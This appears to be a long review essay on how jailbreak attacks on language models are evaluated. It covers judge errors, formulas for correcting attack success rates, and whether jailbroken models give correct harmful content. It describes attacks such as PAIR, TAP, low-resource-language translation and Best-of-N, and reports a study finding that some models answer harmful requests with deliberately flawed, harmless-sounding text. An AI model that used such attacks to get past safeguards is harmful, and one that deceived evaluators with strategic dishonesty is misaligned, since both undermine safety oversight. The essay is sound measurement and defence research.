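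Neither case shows that the original rate was wrong, because the target, judge and program may all have differed slightly from the originals.

Other mismatches look like failed reproductions but come from testing a different model. TAP's published success rate on GPT-4o was 94%, and the rebuilt version reached 86%. Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same test set and judge, and TAP never succeeded on GPT-5.1. Testing only the newer model could therefore make the paper's results look exaggerated.

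The results of Nguyen and colleagues could be misread in a similar way. They tested smaller open models, adapted the attacks to the computing power they had, and state that they did not intend to reproduce the original scores. Under one of their judges, PAIR succeeded on 8% to 34% of goals, depending on the model, compared with a published 62% on GPT-4.

### Why a matching rate is not enough

A rebuilt attack can also reach the published rate for the wrong reasons. ReNeLLM had a published rate of 58.9%, and Fang and colleagues' full system got 72.4%. When they removed the planner, the rate fell to 58.0%, which is much closer to the published figure than the full system's result. These are single runs, so chance may have played a role, but a reader who saw only the 58.0% would have no reason to suspect a problem.

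Fang and colleagues recognise this and also compared four rebuilt attacks with the original code. They used eight criteria, such as the order of steps, the prompts and the stopping rule, for a maximum of 16 points. DeepInception scored 16 and nearly matched its published success rate, at 42.0% against 41.6%. Among the others, a larger gap in success rate did not always mean a less faithful program. TrojFill scored 15 although its rate was 9.5 percentage points too low, while ABJ scored 12 and missed by only 4.9 percentage points. All four passed, and most of the lost points were for changed defaults or for extra code that would never run under normal settings.

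Fang and colleagues also ran the original and rebuilt versions of Past Tense side by side on three goals. Both succeeded on the same two goals and failed on the third after using all 20 attempts, although the rebuilt version needed three attempts for a goal that the original achieved in one. This check is more informative than comparing averages because it shows whether the attacks succeed on the same goals and in a similar number of attempts. However, testing three goals can only catch gross errors, and Fang and colleagues describe their extra checks as targeted, not as proof for all 30 attacks.

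Two laboratories can report the same average success rate even if their attacks succeed on different goals. If each reports 31 successes on the same 50 goals, both get 62%, but they may have as few as 12 successful goals in common. Checking the overlap requires the results for each goal, and ideally the transcripts.

Even if a reproduction agreed with the original paper on every goal, the choice of judge would remain open. Nguyen and colleagues also tested DeepInception, the closest match in Fang and colleagues' audit. On the same 150 responses, the success rate was 66% when judged by a keyword list, 37% by a language model following written criteria, and 0% by a trained classifier.

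## Does the judge count failures as successes?

When three judges disagree as widely as they did on DeepInception, some of them may be making mistakes. A judge can count a failed attack as a success, which is a false positive and raises the attack success rate. It can also count a successful attack as a failure, which is a miss and lowers the rate.

*JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 jailbreak papers from May 2023 to April 2024. Commercial chat models were the most common judges, followed by keyword lists and then people.

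### How each kind of judge works

Suppose a company has trained its model to refuse baking questions, and someone uses a jailbreak to ask for a sponge cake recipe. A useful response would give the ingredients, quantities, oven temperature and baking time.

A keyword judge searches the response for phrases such as "I am sorry" and records a success if it finds none. It would count "Baking is a rewarding hobby, so gather your materials and begin" as a success, although nobody could bake a cake from it, and would count a complete recipe that opens with "I am sorry" as a failure. Researchers still use keyword judges because they cost nothing to run. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases as its main judge for about 215,000 responses, and also reports results from a language-model judge.

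The choice of phrases also matters. Ran and colleagues tried 11 keyword judges on responses that people had already labelled. Ten of them found between 74% and 94% of the real successes, but only 53% to 58% of the responses they counted as successes actually were. The eleventh found just 4% of the real successes.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. The popular HarmBench classifier, for instance, is a version of Llama 2 13B that takes a response and a description of the request, and outputs yes or no. Such a classifier can learn the wrong cues. If most of the recipes in its training data were numbered lists, it might miss a recipe told as a conversation between two bakers, or mistake a numbered list of kitchen equipment for a recipe.

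Some researchers have used content moderation classifiers, which look for offensive or dangerous language. But a harmful answer can be polite, and OpenAI's moderation classifier found only 9% and 3% of the successes in the two datasets that Ran and colleagues used. The classifier that gave DeepInception 0% was also trained for a somewhat different task. Its training data recorded which of two responses people preferred for helpfulness and harmlessness, which may be a poor guide to whether a response answers a harmful request.

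A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives the request, the response and scoring instructions, often called a rubric. The best-known rubric is StrongREJECT, from *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). It combines ratings for specificity and convincingness but gives every refusal a score of zero. Souly and colleagues added this rule because a model that answered an irrelevant question could otherwise get a high score.

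Suppose the judge gives the vague baking response 2 for specificity and 5 for convincingness. The score is then (2 + 5 − 2) / 8, or 0.625, which passes a threshold of 0.5. A fluent response with very little detail can count as a success. Under its instructions, the judge should treat a response with no specific help as a refusal, which guards against this, but it should also choose the higher rating when unsure. Which instruction has more effect depends on the model used as the judge.

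Souly and colleagues report average scores, which are not attack success rates. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the responses were perfect and half were useless, or that all of them were mediocre.

Researchers usually check automated judges against human ratings. Souly and colleagues asked their raters to imagine being the malicious user and to grade how much each response would help them. But a rater might see the apology at the start of a response and overlook the harmful instructions below it, and two raters might disagree about instructions that omit a necessary detail, such as a temperature.

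Mistakes like the first one happen. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, had two people label 80 harmful responses surrounded by added harmless text. The raters disagreed on five, and in two of those an opening refusal had misled one of them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, had reviewers relabel 84 responses on which an automated judge and a human rater had disagreed. The reviewers, who saw neither verdict, overturned 18 of the human labels.

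### The 2024 comparison with human ratings

Souly and colleagues compared nine automated judges with human ratings, using responses from four models to 17 jailbreaks. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Dolphin, a model without safety training that they added because few of the jailbreaks worked on the others. Five raters graded the responses, and the median grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, served as the reference for each of the 1,361 responses. Five of the nine judges give a good idea of the spread:

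| Judge | Average score minus human score | Average size of error | Average size of error where people gave a score above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 |
| GPT-4 Judge (language model) | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 |
| OpenAI moderation | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 |

The keyword list overrated the responses by almost half the scale. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it also tended to give high ranks to jailbreaks that people ranked low. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the StrongREJECT rubric.

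The last column shows that most of StrongREJECT's advantage came from correctly giving low scores to worthless responses. On responses that people considered at least partly helpful to an attacker, it was only slightly more accurate than GPT-4 Judge.

StrongREJECT ran this test itself, and its guidelines for raters defined success in much the same way as its rubric. That probably helped the rubric a little, though the HarmBench classifier, which another group built, did almost as well. The target models are now several generations old. The rubric's results apply only to GPT-4o-mini, the judge model used in the test, so a different model following the same rubric needs its own test.

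### From 96.0% to 2.7%

Nguyen and colleagues did use a different model. Their judges were a keyword list, the preference-trained classifier, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions. With 50 goals on each of Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, every attack had 150 cases. The rates for four of the attacks, averaged over the three models, were:

| Attack | Keyword list | Classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
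|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The low-resource language attack translates each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, languages with relatively little training text, and translates the responses back into English. It scored highest of the eight attacks under the keyword list and the classifier, and lowest under the StrongREJECT-style judge.

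Nguyen and colleagues then read the 50 Vicuna responses that a scoring model had selected for this attack. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. For example, a request in Zulu for a cake recipe would get the reply "Give me a recipe for a sponge cake." Such a reply contains no refusal phrase, so the keyword list counts it as a success.

The classifier did little better here. It counted 40 of 50 responses as successes for this attack on Vicuna. If these were the same 50 responses that Nguyen and colleagues read, at least 21 of the 40 were translations, because 31 of the responses were translations and the classifier rejected only ten responses in total.

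This makes 2.7% look much closer to the truth than 96.0%, but it doesn't show that the StrongREJECT-style judge is accurate in general. Nguyen and colleagues did not check Qwen3-30B's verdicts against human labels. They also used Qwen3-30B to write the prompts for PAP, an attack that rewords requests to be more persuasive, and that judge ranked PAP first. On Vicuna, the judge counted PAP as successful on all 50 goals, while the classifier counted it as successful on nine. Without human labels for those responses, nobody can tell which figure is more accurate.

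### Measuring a judge's mistakes

Precision and recall describe how a judge compares with human labels. Precision is the share of the judge's recorded successes that are real, so it is low when the judge counts many failures as successes. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge finds, so it is low when the judge misses many of them.

Gao measured both on 596 responses that HarmBench's developers had collected to test their classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct. The last column below follows from Gao's other figures:

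| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of responses counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier found 263 of the 270 real successes but also counted 52 failures as successes. The three language models mostly missed real successes, and Qwen2.5-3B found only 16 of them. Depending on which of the four judges it used, a paper could have reported an attack success rate from 3% to 53% for the same responses.

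Gao also added harmless text to responses that each judge had correctly counted as successes, leaving the harmful part unchanged. Adding a single refusal sentence at the start reversed between 39% and 88% of the language models' verdicts, but only 0.4% of the classifier's. However, an attack that used the classifier's internal calculations reversed 21 of 30 verdicts.

Gao concludes that researchers should prefer a dedicated classifier to a language model. The evidence is limited, because the three language models were small, Gao did not tune their instructions, and the classifier was tested on its own developers' data, which gave it an advantage. Larger models with better instructions can do much better. Timm and colleagues use GPT-5.4-mini to score each response in three ways, and count an attack as successful only if the response passes all three. Compared with 600 human labels, this judge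 wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes, so it is more likely to understate an attack's success rate than to overstate it.

Those error rates slightly understate the judge's errors. After the first round of labelling, the judge had missed 28.5% of the successes, and the rate fell when reviewers overturned some of the human labels. The reviewers looked only at cases where the judge and the rater disagreed, so they would not have caught mistakes that both made.

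### Correcting the reported rate

If the precision and recall are known, a reader can estimate what the success rate would have been with human labels. Multiplying the observed rate by precision removes the false positives and leaves the real successes that the judge found. Dividing by recall then adds back the ones it missed:

$$\text{corrected ASR} = \text{observed ASR} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

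For an observed rate of 60% and Gao's figures for the HarmBench classifier, this gives 60% × 0.835 / 0.974, or about 51%. Gao's version multiplies by precision only, which gives 50%. The difference is small because this classifier misses few successful attacks. For Qwen2.5-7B on Gao's data, multiplying by precision alone would change 8.4% to 7.9%, although the human-labeled rate was 45%.

The correction works only if the new responses contain about the same proportion of successes as the labelled ones, because precision depends on that proportion. In Gao's data, the classifier counted 52 of 326 failures (16%) as successes. Suppose an attack succeeds on 5% of responses. The classifier would find nearly all of those successes but would also count 16% of the failures, giving a success rate of about 20%. Three quarters of the counted successes would be false positives. The formula above, which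 uses a precision of 0.835, would lower the rate only to 17%, more than three times the true rate.

Even the 60% example has this problem. The classifier would have reported about 53% on the same mix as in Gao's data, so a rate of 60% suggests that the mix has changed.

A better formula uses the false-positive rate, the share of failures that the judge wrongly accepts, because this doesn't depend directly on the mix. If θ is the true success rate, the judge's recorded successes are the real ones it finds plus the failures it accepts:

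$$\text{observed ASR} = \text{recall} \times \theta + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed ASR} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

This corrects the weak attack's 20% back to 5%, and the 60% to 54%. Epidemiologists have used the formula since the 1970s to correct for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges. Both corrections apply to single responses. Picking the best of several responses per goal gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, so researchers who do this need to check the judge on the whole procedure.

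*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes two ways the better formula can fail. One is when the judge is weak. If its recall is barely higher than its false-positive rate, the formula divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies small errors. For Qwen2.5-7B in Gao's test, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate would become an error of about six points in the corrected rate.

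The other problem is that recall and the false-positive rate may differ between target models. Fiedler tested this on exam questions, where the right answers are known. Two judges marked Qwen 2.5's biology answers much more accurately than Gemma 3's. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them produced a confident result with the wrong model ahead. A jailbreak paper could go wrong in the same way if it measures its judge's errors on one attack and uses them to correct another attack's success rate.

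### Do the errors stay the same across attacks?

Judges often disagree with human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on responses from several attacks and four open models. On plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier's agreement with people ranged from 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to 58% on Gemma 27B's. Accuracy also varied with the attack and the topic. The judge used by Timm and colleagues missed 33% of the successes in biology but 11% in cybersecurity.

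The title refers to the finding that the judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. This sounds worse than it is, because people labelled only the responses that a StrongREJECT classifier had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore contains few of the plain refusals that almost any judge would get right, and a judge with 55% accuracy on it might do much better on a complete set of responses.

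In the screening, the StrongREJECT classifier flagged 6,642 responses, but people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The other 78% were false positives. (The paper prints these two percentages the wrong way round.) Souly and colleagues had found almost no bias in their own trained version of StrongREJECT in 2024, so a good result on one set of attacks and models doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A different selection of attacks would also change the 22% figure.

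A judge can also count successes as failures. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defences, had a person label 618 responses, mostly ones where its automated judge had been undecided or inconsistent. On these responses, the judge had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.69. Using the human labels where they were available raised the attack success rate by up to six percentage points, depending on the defence.

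A paper that compares attacks can tolerate some judge error if the error is about the same for each attack. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) tests this by having a person label 250 responses from the four conditions in one of its experiments, with extra responses from just above and below the judge's threshold, where mistakes are most likely. The judge and the person agreed on 80% of them. The paper estimates that human labels would change each condition's success rate by somewhere between a 3.4-point decrease and a 7.2-point increase, without reversing any of the main findings. These per-condition estimates are more useful to a reader than an overall accuracy figure, and most teams could manage to label 250 responses.

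### Six judges on the same responses

Most papers test their judge on their own data, which makes the results hard to compare. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) ran six published judges on two sets of human-labelled responses in September 2026. JailbreakQR has 400 responses from four models to five attacks. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to eight attacks, with refusals removed. Five of the judges ran on the same language model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen, so that differences between them would come from their methods. The sixth was the HarmBench classifier.

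Mu compares the judges by F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. JADES scored highest on both datasets, with 92.5% and 89.3%. It breaks a request into weighted sub-questions, scores the response on each, and adds up the results. For the sponge cake, the sub-questions might cover the ingredients, quantities, temperature and time. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.8% and 85.0%, and the HarmBench classifier was close behind, with 88.5% on JailbreakQR. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, scored 81.2% and 69.6%.

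JADES's result on JailbreakQR is somewhat suspect because the same team made both. Its lead on JailMeter-Eva is more convincing because the developers of a competing judge made that dataset. StrongREJECT's second place weakens Gao's case for always preferring a classifier, since a larger language model with a good rubric did at least as well. However, Mu did not run every judge as released, so the original versions could give different results.

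Accuracy and overall success rate can both make a judge look better than it is. On JailMeter-Eva, JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5% accurate, but a judge that called every response a failure would have been 78% accurate, because people had labelled only 73 of the 330 responses as successes. Mu's precision and F1 figures imply that JailbreakBench's judge counted 85 successes, 30 of them false, and missed 18 real ones. These errors largely cancel out in the total, giving a success rate of 26% against 22% from the human labels, so comparing only the two rates would make the judge seem quite accurate.

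### Different definitions of success

A defender of the keyword list could reply that it is meant to measure how often a model fails to refuse, not how often its answers are useful. By that standard, 96.0% may be a fair result. That rate matters to someone who wants to know whether safety training makes a model refuse, even if the responses are worthless. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of definitions of a successful jailbreak. The loosest counts any response that isn't a refusal, while the strictest requires complete, correct instructions that would work. The paper adopts the strictest definition but acknowledges that looser ones have their uses.

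Human raters apply different definitions too. Souly and colleagues told their raters to look up facts and take off points for errors. The raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled a response as harmful if it showed an intention to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. The same response could therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in the other without anyone making a mistake. In Mu's comparison, a partial success in JailbreakQR counts as a success, which favours judges with a lenient definition.

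As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a disagreement between two judges does not by itself show that either is wrong. They may use different definitions of success, or share a definition and make different errors. Taking a majority vote of several judges is not a reliable fix, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

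To find out whether a judge is wrong, researchers have to define success and then have people label a sample of responses by that definition. The reply about definitions justifies using the keyword list to measure refusals, but it does not justify a paper's claim that the models answered 96.0% of harmful requests. Vicuna did not answer the request in at least 31 of the 50 responses that Nguyen and colleagues read.

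## Did the model give real harmful information or make it up?

Even a perfect judge of compliance can overstate the danger, because a model can comply with a request and get the answer wrong. For example, the model that refuses baking questions could respond to a jailbreak in four ways:

| Kind of response | Example | Did the refusal fail? | Could anyone bake the cake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with baking." | No | No |
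| Empty compliance | "Of course!", followed by a history of sponge cake | Yes | No |
| Invented content | A detailed recipe that says to bake for five minutes at 60°C | Yes | No |
| Correct content | A detailed recipe that works | Yes | Yes |

A careful reader can usually spot empty compliance, but automated judges sometimes miss it. In an example from *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), someone asked how to secretly mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices, but the model explained how to investigate a compromised wallet. A language-model judge counted this as a successful jailbreak.

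Invented content is harder to spot because the reader has to know the subject. Anyone who bakes would question a baking temperature of 60°C, but few raters could say whether a chemical procedure works. The StrongREJECT rubric doesn't solve this because it scores how specific and convincing a response is, and a false procedure can be both.

*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* tested whether a judge that followed the StrongREJECT rubric could detect unusable instructions. The judge accepted 136 of 137 ordinary how-to guides from wikiHow. The researchers then rearranged the steps so that at least one came before something it depended on, and the judge changed its verdict on only two of the 136. A language model had identified which steps depended on which, and it may have made mistakes, so a few of the rearranged guides may still have been usable.

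### The 2024 experiments on capability loss

Souly and colleagues became interested in answer quality when they tried to reproduce a published attack success rate of 43% on GPT-4. The attack translated requests into Scots Gaelic, and the paper reporting it printed part of a response that seemed to contain dangerous instructions. When they ran the attack and read the full responses, Souly and colleagues found that most were vacuous or incoherent. They suspected that jailbreaks make a model more willing to answer but less able to answer well.

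A poor response from a normal target model may come from reluctance or from inability. "A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" therefore tested whether jailbreaks make a model less capable, using 37 jailbreaks in two experiments where reluctance should play no part. The first applied the jailbreaks to 313 forbidden requests, sent them to Dolphin, a model without safety training, and scored the responses with the StrongREJECT rubric. The second used the jailbreaks to ask GPT-4o 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

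They compared these scores with how often each jailbreak avoided a refusal on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that avoided the most refusals tended to produce the worst answers. The results appear as scatter plots with one point per jailbreak, and the main text doesn't give an average loss.

This pattern may come partly from the keyword list used to count refusals. By that measure, a jailbreak that confuses a model into writing nonsense would look good at overcoming refusals and bad at preserving answers. But the low scores don't depend on the keyword list, so the experiments are still good evidence that some jailbreaks make answers worse.

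### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss without judging harmful text. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, using either a system prompt instruction or extra training. With the instruction, Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of primary-school maths problems. They then attacked the models with eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers against the answer key.

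The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy under the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The original accuracy is measured before the researchers taught the model to refuse, and the accuracy under the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered. Llama 3.1 70B originally got 93.9% of the maths problems right. PAIR's tax was 91%, so only about 8% of the answers obtained with PAIR were correct.

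The paper defines a successful jailbreak inconsistently. In one passage, a jailbreak succeeds only if it produces the correct answer, which would make the accuracy under any jailbreak 100%. The formulas count any answer as a success, and the results make sense only under this second definition.

Adding a contrary instruction to the system prompt did not reduce accuracy, and retraining the model to answer again reduced it only slightly, so the loss of accuracy under other attacks came from those particular jailbreaks and not from the refusal training. Unlike Souly and colleagues, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy.

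The two studies also reach very different conclusions about PAIR. Souly and colleagues named it as one of the few effective jailbreaks. One possible reason for the difference is that their rubric rewards convincing answers without checking them. Another is that PAIR rewrites the request, which may matter little for a general question but can ruin a maths problem.

To test a model's existing safety training, Nikolić and colleagues had GPT-4o reword maths problems to be about harmful subjects, such as counting bombs. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. PAIR and TAP got it to answer more than 99%, but jailbreaks reduced its accuracy by up to 26%. The researchers used problems about unicorns and other fantasy subjects as a comparison, to make sure that strange wording alone did not explain the errors.

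### Newer models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was about the same on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. But Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found a large difference between weaker and stronger Claude models. The Anthropic team tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%.

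Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request with a code or cipher, and the weaker models often failed to decode it, which accounts for much of Haiku's loss. Nikolić and colleagues mostly used other kinds of attack, which may be why model size made so little difference in their study.

The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning. It averaged 21.8% across the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12.0% on a set that mainly tests recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%.

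These averages include many jailbreaks that Anthropic's filters would block. The most effective attack against those filters, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, got past them on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model. Under this attack, Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy at maximum thinking effort. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model's answers less useful. Their results support this, although they tested only one company's models.

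Multiple-choice questions are a limited test of fabrication because a model that picks from a list has little room to make anything up. The questions were also harmless, so nothing in them would cause the model to withhold information.

### Deliberately wrong answers

Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that some leading models, instead of refusing harmful requests, respond with text that sounds dangerous but contains subtle errors or is otherwise harmless in practice. More capable models were better at this. A model could therefore lose almost no accuracy on a biology exam and still give an attacker false instructions.

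The validity study took 154 responses from models that had chosen this kind of dishonesty and gave them to six judges, all running on Gemini 3 Flash. Since the models had intended the responses to be wrong, an ideal judge of correctness would accept very few:

| Judge | Responses accepted as successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Language model with simple instructions | 57.8% |
| The same, with web search | 57.1% |
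| StrongREJECT | 95.5% |
| JADES | 79.2% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% |
| SEAV | 42.2% |

StrongREJECT and JADES did best in Mu's comparison with human labels, but here they accepted most of the false answers. SEAV, the study's own judge, splits a response into steps, searches the web for evidence on each one, checks their order and scores the whole response. It accepted 42.2% of the false answers, but only 18.2% with a different language model and search service, so its results depend heavily on its setup. Nobody checked the 154 responses one by one, and some may have been correct even though the model chose to answer falsely.

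SEAV also rejected some multi-step responses that existing datasets had labelled as successes: 26 of 51 from JailbreakBench, 17 of 49 from WildGuardMix and 15 of 68 from GPTFuzz. It rejected none of the 77 from JailbreakQR. Independent experts have not decided whether SEAV's judgments or the earlier labels are right.

### Checking correctness safely

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, combined several checks in a benchmark called BabyBLUE. It has three stages:

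1. The HarmBench classifier gives a yes or no, and a language model without safety training reviews each yes.
2. Two checks on the text remove responses that are incoherent or ignore the details in the request.
3. Depending on the request, the system runs the code, compares the facts with reference answers or measures how abusive the text is.

Mei and colleagues wrote or modified 100 requests to suit these checks. Their results for each model, averaged here over seven attacks, were:

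| Target model | AdvBench keyword list | HarmBench classifier | BabyBLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43% | 26% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 41% | 22% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 54% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 52% | 28% |

BabyBLUE starts with the responses that the classifier accepts and can only remove some, so its lower rates don't by themselves show that it is more accurate. A comparison with human experts on 200 responses is better evidence. The classifier accepted 40 failures and missed 20 successes, while BabyBLUE accepted 11 failures and missed 22 successes. The requests were ones where invented content is hard to detect, so the drop in accepted failures might be smaller on an ordinary test set.

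Code is the easiest content to check. Mei and colleagues run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't affect other systems, and then reset the environment. Code that runs but doesn't do what the attacker wanted counts as a failure. If the code has a syntax error, they compare it with a reference solution, because an attacker might be able to fix it.

Testing a weapon recipe by following it would be dangerous, so for chemistry and biology, a language model compares each response with reference answers written by volunteer experts. Without a reference answer, the model relies on its own knowledge and may accept an error it would have made itself.

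Souly and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing requests that someone with internet access could answer well in under an hour. Raters can look up the facts, and publishing the responses gives attackers little new information. For more dangerous subjects, qualified experts need to grade the responses under controlled access. Nikolić and colleagues also want developers to give researchers versions of their models without refusal training. Comparing such a version's answers with the jailbroken model's would show whether the jailbreak made an answer worse or the model could not have answered correctly anyway.

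### Claims to have extracted a secret

People sometimes report that a jailbreak made a chatbot reveal its hidden system prompt. The text may be real, but a model can write plausible instructions that it never received. Getting the same text several times is weak evidence that it is real, since a model can repeat text it made up. The company could confirm the text, but outsiders have nothing to compare it with.

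Testers can avoid this problem by planting a secret. If they put a random 16-digit number in the system prompt and nowhere else, a single guess has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being right, so an exact match shows that the model revealed the real number. Evertz and colleagues used a planted key in the experiments on model snapshots. Answers to BabyBLUE's privacy questions can also be checked because they are public facts about celebrities, but a model could guess some of them.

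If an attack recovers a secret that the tester planted in a system prompt, it can extract system prompt text in the tester's own setup, but a prompt supposedly taken from a commercial chatbot could still be made up.

### When a false answer still counts

A false answer still shows that the refusal failed, which is a good argument against requiring correctness. In *Rethinking How to Evaluate Language Model Jailbreak*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2024) deal with this by judging separately whether the response breaks the provider's rules, whether it gives information relevant to the request, and whether that information is truthful for the purpose of the request. A fabricated news story passes the last test if the attacker asked for fake news.

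An attacker who wants to embarrass the company needs only a response that breaks the rules, while one who wants help with a crime needs a response that meets all three criteria. Existing judges were often better at detecting broken rules than at detecting truthful answers. On responses from one attack, a keyword list had an F1 score of 0.82 for broken rules and 0.56 for truthfulness, while a language-model judge had 0.88 and 0.73.

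The validity study acknowledges that for some requests, such as threats against an identifiable person, any response other than a refusal is a failure. Wrong instructions can also injure whoever follows them. And if the accuracy lost to jailbreaking keeps shrinking, as Zhu and colleagues expect, a jailbreak that gets false answers from one model may get correct ones from its successor.

The right measure depends on what the paper claims. Suppose an attack gets a model to attempt an answer to 31 of 50 harmful requests, and five of those answers are correct. The success rate is 62% (31 of 50) if the paper claims that the attack gets past the model's refusals, but 10% (5 of 50) if it claims that the attack gives attackers working instructions.

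## How much of the rate comes from repeated attempts and chance?

Many papers count a goal as a success if any of up to K attempts succeeds, a scoring rule called best-of-K. Extra attempts can therefore raise the reported success rate. An attack that succeeds on 31 of 50 goals has a 62% success rate whether it made one attempt at each goal or a hundred.

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts don't affect each other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all K fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>K</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

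$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. Over 90 attempts it has about a 60% chance of working at least once, and over 400 attempts about 98%.

The same formula applies to a judge's mistakes. Suppose an attack never works, but the judge wrongly accepts 2% of the responses. With 50 attempts per goal, the judge will accept at least one response for about 64% of the goals (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> = 0.636), and the paper will report that as the success rate.

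That calculation assumes independent mistakes. A judge that correctly rejects one refusal will probably reject the next, similar refusal too, so the real effect may well be smaller. It can still matter a great deal for attacks that make many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested the Best-of-N attack with up to 10,000 attempts per goal. If mistakes were independent, even a judge that wrongly accepted one failed attempt in 10,000 would pass 63% of the goals for which all 10,000 attempts failed. The study found that Best-of-N benefited disproportionately from false positives.

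### Easy goals and hard goals

The formula applies to a single goal. If some goals are harder than others, using a test set's average success rate in the formula gives too high a result. For example, suppose 10% of attempts succeed on half the goals and none succeed on the other half. The average is 5%, so the formula predicts success on 92% of goals within 50 attempts. The true figure is just under 50%, because more attempts don't help with the goals that never succeed.

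Real results show the same gap. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan measured how often strong prompt injections got past Claude Opus 4.5. These attacks are not jailbreaks, but the arithmetic is the same:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Prediction if every attempt had a 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
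| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the slower growth. For each goal, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But attacks succeed on the easy goals early, leaving mostly hard ones, so the average success rate over all goals rises more and more slowly.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this pattern to predict the results of large numbers of attempts. They assume that the goals' individual success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For large K, this gives

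$$\text{ASR}_K \approx 1 - C\,K^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* and α depend on the attack, the target, the judge and the test set. A small α means that many goals almost never succeed, so extra attempts help less. From 100 attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (Those figures come from their abstract; their introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.)

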